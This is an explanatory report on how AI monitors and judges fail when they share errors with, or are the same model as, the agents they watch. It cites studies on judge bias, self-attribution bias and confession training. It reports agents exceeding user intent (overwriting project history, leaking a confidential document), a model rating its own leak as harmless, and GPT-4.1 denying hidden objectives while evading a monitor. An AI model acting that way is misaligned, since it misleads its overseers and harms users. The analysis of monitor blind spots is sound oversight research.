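An AI monitor may make the same mistakes as the AI agent it watches. Suppose an agent deletes a folder because its name suggests it was left over from an old test, but the folder holds a customer's only copy of some records. A monitor with similar training may make the same assumption and fail to flag the deletion.

The monitor is then least accurate on the cases the agent gets wrong, and this can't be seen from its overall accuracy. Suppose the monitor and the agent are each right 90% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. By the earlier formula for two monitors, the monitor will misjudge 55% of the cases the agent got wrong.

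### Checking every action before it happens

The main advantage of an AI monitor is that it can keep up with the agent it watches. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and a monitor can stop a harmful one only by judging it before the agent carries it out. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they approve single actions partly out of habit.

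Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and in each session replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check that uses a Claude model blocked 89%. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were also not guarding their own files, and people may do better when their own files are at risk. The comparison includes no false-alarm rate for either side. Still, the gap is very large, and the testers' decline was much steeper than any in the mammogram study.

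A person behind this check would have added little, because people tended to miss the commands that it missed. The check let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a Claude model monitors a Claude agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version raised false alarms on 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

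The agent had presumably read the request the same way, or it would not have tried. A model from another family might have read it more strictly, but Anthropic reports no such comparison. Anthropic gives the check only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Adding the agent's explanations and the output of its tools made the check less accurate. An agent's justifications may be especially convincing to a model that reasons the same way.

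### Judges give similar models higher marks

The clearest measurements of this problem come from AI judges, which mark other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models on 8,707 hard exam questions. The models answered in their own words, and the judges had no answer key, so they relied on their own knowledge. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, and Goel and colleagues used those answers to measure each model's true accuracy and, with CAPA, its similarity to each judge.

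AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

Accuracy explains part of the 0.84 correlation, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how marks and similarity are related after removing what accuracy predicts from each. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges, so similarity accounted for between 12% and 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy left unexplained. The effect was larger for small judges, and all nine were far less capable than the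 models that companies now use as monitors. The experiment can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities.

Kim and colleagues used a simpler kind of judge. They took the most accurate model from each developer and counted another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated models that were more accurate. Both errors follow from how this marking works:

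judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of answers where both make the same mistake − share of answers where the model is right and the judge is wrong.

An AI judge passes wrong answers that match its own mistakes, which mostly helps weak models because they make more mistakes. It also marks down correct answers to questions it can't answer itself, which mostly hurts strong models because they give more of those answers.

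### What happens to 100 errors

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The judge also gets 100 wrong, 60 that the system got wrong and 40 that the system got right. The judge passes any answer that matches its own.

The judge catches 40 of the 100 errors because it answers those questions correctly itself. How many of the other 60 it catches depends on how often it chooses the same wrong answer as the model it is judging. The table uses the three rates from Kim and colleagues' exam data: chance, the average pair of models, and the two closely related Llama models.

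| Wrong answers that match | Errors approved | Errors caught | System's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (chance) | 20 | 80 | 88.0% |
| 60% (average pair) | 36 | 64 | 89.6% |
| 97% (close relatives) | 58 | 42 | 91.8% |

The system's true accuracy is 90% in every row. The close relative catches about half as many errors as the judge at chance agreement and makes the system look better than it is. A company that looked only at the last column might well choose the worst judge. In practice, a close relative would probably also be wrong on more than 60 of the 100 questions.

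A monitor that only decides whether an action was acceptable does worse than this judge, because if it judges 60 of an agent's 100 bad actions acceptable, it misses all 60.

### Leniency towards familiar text

A judge can also prefer an answer from a model in its own family even when no factual mistake is involved. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models choose between pairs of answers, none of which were the judge's own.

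Awuni and colleagues measured AI judges' bias toward their own model family by comparing how much support the same answers received from different judges. Judges from all four families favored answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Qwen's answers, for example, won 62% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the others. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading, because the result mostly reflected the quality of the answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge seemed biased by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

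Familiarity may be part of the reason. The judges gave each token in a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this is only an association. The order of the answers also mattered. Swapping the two answers in a pair changed which one the judge preferred 55% of the time.

*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, provides some evidence from newer models on a task closer to monitoring. Its judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. This may mostly be leniency towards a judge's own responses rather than to those of other models in its family. Hiding which model wrote a response would probably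 not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges favoured their own medical answers even when nobody told them who had written which answer, and revealing the authors slightly reduced this preference.

### A stronger monitor or a more different one?

If a company's best model does its coding, the company can monitor that agent with the same model or a close relative, which is capable but may share the agent's errors, or with a weaker model that is less likely to share them.

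Weak AI monitors miss a lot of misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 cases of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless version. Open models missed more misbehaviour than proprietary ones. Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model on about 154,000 examples, but it improved mainly on the kinds of misbehaviour it was trained on, so a company can't easily turn a weak model into a good general monitor this way.

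A weak monitor also raises false alarms about good work that it doesn't understand. Suppose an agent is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a monitor that flags any answer different from its own is right in 80. The agent must be right and the monitor wrong in at least 15 cases, so the monitor flags at least 15 of the agent's 95 correct answers. If the agent improves and the monitor doesn't, this minimum number of false alarms rises.

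In code review, the reviewer's strength seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and revise programs.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
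| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Opus 4.7 wrote better code than GPT-5.5. Its reviews helped GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5's reviews did Opus more harm than good, even though the difference between the two models was the same in both cases. Opus's code also had fewer failures for a reviewer to fix, and the direct comparison between the two mixed pairs was not statistically significant. The reviewers also rewrote the code, so a mistaken reviewer could break a working program, whereas a mistaken monitor would only raise a false alarm about it.

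The best evidence for difference comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), in which Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 37 open models check one another's solutions to nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's gain as the share of approved solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. If 60% of solutions are right, and a checker approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the approved solutions are right, a gain of 22 points. If it instead approves 60% of the wrong ones, the gain drops to 9 points.

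Checking helped more when the solutions came from a different model family than the checker's own. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong ones it approved. Models that were better at solving the problems approved more wrong solutions from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from unrelated models. A stronger monitor therefore helps most when it is unrelated to the agent. A company might get a monitor that is both strong and unrelated by using another developer's model, if it is willing to send its transcripts to a rival.

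How capable a monitor must be depends on what it checks. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with logic and mathematics than with questions of fact. A person can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve it, but has to know a fact to check it. Similarly, a fairly weak monitor may notice that an agent deleted a folder it was told to keep, but finding a subtle flaw in encryption code may take as much skill as writing the code.

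A rough calculation shows when a weaker, unrelated monitor is more useful than a stronger one that shares a blind spot with the agent. Suppose the stronger monitor misses every bad action in the shared blind spot and catches 95% of the rest. The weaker monitor catches 70% of bad actions, both inside and outside that blind spot. The last column assumes that an alert from either monitor is enough and that their misses outside the blind spot are independent.

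| Bad actions in the shared blind spot | Caught by the strong monitor | Caught by the different monitor | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 70% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 57% | 70% | 87.1% |

The strong monitor is the better choice unless more than about 26% of the agent's bad actions fall in the shared blind spot. Using both monitors catches more bad actions in every row, but also causes more false alarms.

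An OpenAI researcher has publicly defended relying mainly on the company's most capable models as monitors, partly because most of the misconduct the company sees comes from agents trying too hard to complete their task or to appear to have completed it. The researcher added that, in practice, several monitors check each session, including older models.

This reason bears more on intentions than on shared error. A monitor that deliberately cooperated with another system would recognise its misconduct and hide it, but shared error requires no such intent. An agent focused only on finishing its task is not trying to recruit anyone, but a monitor with the same focus may excuse the agent's actions because the task got done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned much like this when it gave the unrequested production run a score of 2.

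Older models from the same company may not differ enough to help much, because GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's errors had a correlation of 0.76 in Apollo Research's comparison. Even large panels share errors. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known answers for each model it grades. A company could do something similar with real failures of its own agent, found by users or in security logs. If its monitor catches a much smaller share of these than of equally serious failures by an unrelated agent, the monitor is probably too similar to the agent it watches.

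### When neither strength nor difference is enough

Sometimes no available model makes a good monitor. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 programs that the ten had written. Half of the programs were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same model.

Seven reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Reviewers judged both programs in a pair correctly only 4 to 19% of the time. Every reviewer's rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for wrong programs than for correct ones, so its balanced accuracy was 57.5% or less.

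A company that replaced a Claude reviewer with a GPT reviewer here would catch more wrong programs, mostly because the GPT reviewer applies a stricter threshold. The company might mistake this for removing a blind spot.

A lenient reviewer can also notice more than its verdicts show. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code worked but still approved the change, while in 106 it raised no concern. A different model might help with the 106. For the 163, changing the instructions so that a specific concern triggers an alert may be enough, though some of those concerns may have been about harmless things.

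The reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* may also have lacked information they needed, and a better model can't make up for that. After Apollo Research found attacks that got past the check on Claude's actions, Anthropic improved the check mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never received, the check then caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

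## Can an AI system monitor itself?

Suppose an agent has just emailed a confidential document to an outsider. A company can ask the agent, in the same conversation, how risky that was. The company can also show the email to another copy of the agent in a new conversation, or to a related model, though models tend to rate the work of related models leniently.

People may use "self-monitoring" for several setups, which fail in different ways. An agent asked to review its actions in the same conversation has an added bias towards them. A fresh copy of the model avoids that bias but still has every blind spot in the weights.

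### Judging an action in the same conversation

Self-attribution bias means that a model rates an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on coding and computer-use tasks. The models rated the same action in different places. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In another condition, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the last, the model acted and rated its action in a single reply.

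In the main coding test, models wrote patches (changes to code) for real software bugs and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. Running each project's tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues summarise the ratings with AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen good patch above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the threshold.

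| Where GPT-5 judged its own patch | AUROC | Bad patches caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 95% |
| Later in the same conversation | 0.92 | 63% |
| Same reply as the patch | 0.89 | 54% |

The last column was calculated, not measured in the experiment, by assuming that the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier examples with d′. On this assumption, a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 means that the monitor misses about nine times as many bad patches.

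The bias raised GPT-5's ratings of bad patches more than its ratings of good ones. The two sets of ratings therefore overlap more, so a company can't fully correct for the bias by moving the threshold.

The same bias affected judgements of safety. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that appeared to come from the project's maintainers and told the model to do something insecure. They kept only the patches where the model obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it had written the patch earlier in the same conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

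Merely telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its rating, usually less than half a point out of 10. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before rating did not reliably help either.

Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and did not test long sessions with many actions. The bias appeared in every model they tested, but not in every task. Developers have since replaced all of those models, so the size of the bias in current models is unknown.

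### Why fixed examples give too good a result

Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of transcripts, which lets them compare several monitors on the same cases. But the monitor being tested did not take the actions in those transcripts, so the test can miss self-attribution bias.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when each patch appeared as Sonnet's own earlier message. From this result, a developer would conclude that asking for the rating in the same conversation does not reduce accuracy. Under the table's assumption, the developer would set a threshold expecting to catch 95% of bad patches. If the monitor then behaved as GPT-5 did when rating its own patches, it would catch 63% of the bad ones.

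Those two AUROC figures come from different monitors, so GPT-5 might simply be more biased than Sonnet. To check this, Khullar and colleagues had the models rate one another's patches as well as their own. The inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model rated its own work, so the difference between the monitors can't explain most of the gap.

A model may also react differently to text inserted into its earlier messages than to text it wrote itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some models sometimes detect such insertions, and that models often return to their usual position without mentioning anything odd. Detection depended partly on superficial cues such as formatting. So a test with inserted actions may partly measure how the monitor responds to somebody else's text.

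A better test lets the model act first and then asks it to judge what it really did. This is more work, because every new model needs new transcripts and somebody has to establish which actions were bad. Software tests can do that for patches, but a leaked email has no equivalent. (Fixed examples don't always hide the bias, since it also appeared in some computer-use scenarios that the models had not produced.)

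### Correcting a user but not oneself

Models also correct users' errors more readily than their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model will usually object if a user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, but it may end its own answer without correcting the same claim.

Tsui measures the gap as

1 − (share corrected as the model's own ÷ share corrected as the user's).

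If a model corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its correction rate is 65% lower for its own errors. This gap averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning. Tsui calls it a "self-correction blind spot". It differs from the blind spots described so far because the model can recognise the error when it appears somewhere else.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but failed to use it. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical example in ordinary training sets contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two large sets written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170. Reasoning models had little or no gap.

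Tsui's result seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning did not help. The results may differ because Tsui measured whether a model corrects a mistake while working on the answer, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a judgment of finished work. Training that encourages a model to backtrack may help more with correcting mistakes along the way.

The 64.5% also comes from planted errors. When Tsui took real errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. The rest may include many errors that the model can't recognise in any context, and a fresh copy would miss those too.

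### Is it favouritism?

Earlier studies reported that AI judges prefer their own answers, but much of that preference may come from uncertainty about which answer is better. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to have trouble marking answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own inferior answer with a similarly inferior one from another model. Judges often chose that answer too, and uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

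Some real self-preference remained after the correction. In one test, a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, chose its own inferior answer 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose comparable answers from other models. The correction matters less for self-attribution bias, because Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same action, which is equally hard to judge wherever it appears.

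A model's ratings can also depend on whether it is told that the work is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate one another's choices. The models wrote no story, so a judge could not favour its own style. When the choices were unlabelled, the researchers found no general preference for a model's own choices after adjusting for quality and excluding two judges that mostly gave one of two neighbouring scores. But all ten judges gave higher scores to choices labelled "your own selection" than to choices labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

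The difference was about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 7% of the scale. This is close to the half point out of 10 that Khullar and colleagues treat as small. The two results are therefore fairly consistent, with a label having a small effect and placing the action in the model's own turn having an effect that can be much larger.

A label can also make a model more likely to change its current answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when a counterargument was labeled as their own earlier output. The models seem to favor whatever is labeled as their own more than any particular answer.

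### People can't start afresh

Khullar and colleagues compare self-attribution bias with commitment bias in people, who may put more money into a failing project because they started it. People also tend to remember the options they chose as better than they were. In both people and models, taking an action seems to distort later judgement of it.

A manager can't forget having approved a project, so the usual safeguard is to ask somebody else to review it. Software can copy an AI model's action into a new conversation, where the same model can judge it with no record of having taken it. Khullar and colleagues suggest this as a fairly easy fix. Song (2026) points out in *Cross-Context Review* that, unlike a person coming back from a break, a new session has no memory of the old one, whether a second or a year has passed.

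The causes may differ too, since a manager has a reputation to protect. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that depended on whether an error appeared in the user's turn or the model's own. Shifting this activity towards the pattern for the user's turn made the models correct more of their own errors. This suggests that leaving their own errors uncorrected is partly a habit tied to who is speaking, though larger models may not work the same way.

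Khullar and colleagues stress that a monitor can be biased toward excusing its own actions without deliberately covering for itself. Evidence that a model isn't scheming therefore doesn't show that it judges its own work reliably, and a lenient verdict is only weak evidence that it is scheming.

### What a fresh copy still misses

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had 11 models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3, a newer version of the programming language. The programs included traps such as division, where the same code can give different results. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. In a separate call, each model judged whether its conversion had preserved the program's behaviour, without being told whose work it was.

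On the subtlest group of programs, the models made 262 errors that changed a program's behaviour. Fresh copies approved 83 of them, or 31.7%. The share varied enormously. Six models approved none of their errors, while the other five approved between 21% and 100%. (A model that rejected everything would also approve none, so these rates need false-alarm rates beside them.)

One model stated that the two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently but failed to apply this fact, concluding that the program's behaviour was unchanged because the code used the same division sign. Nothing in the conversation indicated that the code was the model's own, so the error did not come from a bias towards its earlier work, and starting a new conversation would probably not prevent it.

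A fresh copy of a model can still be useful for reviewing that model's work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs as new material and fixed almost two-thirds of those that had failed, but Claude Opus 4.7's code did not improve on net when it reviewed its own work.

Song compared the arrangements directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts by Claude Opus 4.6.

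| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Planted errors found | Share of its findings that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Once in the same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Twice in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Once in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |

The fresh session did better than a second review in the same session, but not clearly better than a single review. Song originally reported a clear advantage over both, then excluded one run whose records could not be confirmed as unedited model output. The evidence is thin, and the experiment may understate the benefit of a fresh session, because the model had not made the planted errors itself and so was less likely to be lenient towards them.

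### The case for asking the model itself

Asking a model to check its own actions in the same conversation costs little, because the provider can reuse much of the computation already done on the transcript. A fresh copy has to process the transcript again, which becomes expensive if it checks every action in a long session.

The model still has its instructions and any reasoning the software has kept. But a company can give the same text to a fresh copy, so the original has an advantage over the copy only if it can report something about its internal workings that never appeared in the text.

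*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states as mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models can, but that some apparent self-knowledge may not require access to internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is sceptical of models trained to explain their own internal activity, arguing that each has an advantage because it already works in its own internal format, which another model has to learn to interpret.

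Without special training, models are poor at reporting what influenced them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asked eleven frontier models whether a user's suggestion had affected their answer. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 66%. Most failed to disclose suggestions that had influenced them. Training raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, from 49% to 86%, so at least some of this ability can be taught.

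Training can also make a model admit misconduct. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it replied honestly when asked whether its answer was true. They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as secretly sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

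Before it was trained to admit simple mistakes, GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden objective every time. Afterwards, it almost always admitted having one when it did, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. The training contained nothing about hidden objectives, so the habit of admitting mistakes had carried over to a very different situation.

The result has limits. Li and colleagues put each hidden objective in the model's instructions, so the model only had to disclose something in its context window. A harmful tendency learned in training might be harder to report. After training, the model still pursued the hidden objectives as successfully as before and evaded a separate GPT-4.1 monitor as often. That monitor caught almost nothing, but Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen tasks that are hard for such monitors, so the comparison doesn't show that confessions generally work better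 than monitoring.

The model made these admissions in the same conversation where it had acted, which is where Khullar and colleagues found the bias. The kind of question may explain why the model made them despite that bias. Li and colleagues mostly asked about facts, such as whether the model had a secret objective, while Khullar and colleagues asked how good or risky an action was. When Li and colleagues asked about harm, the answers revealed less, partly because some of the hidden objectives, such as booking only one airline's expensive flights, were not obviously harmful.

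A company could ask the AI system a factual question at the end of each session and treat an admission as an alert. A denial should not cancel an alert from another monitor, because GPT-4.1 denied everything before its training.
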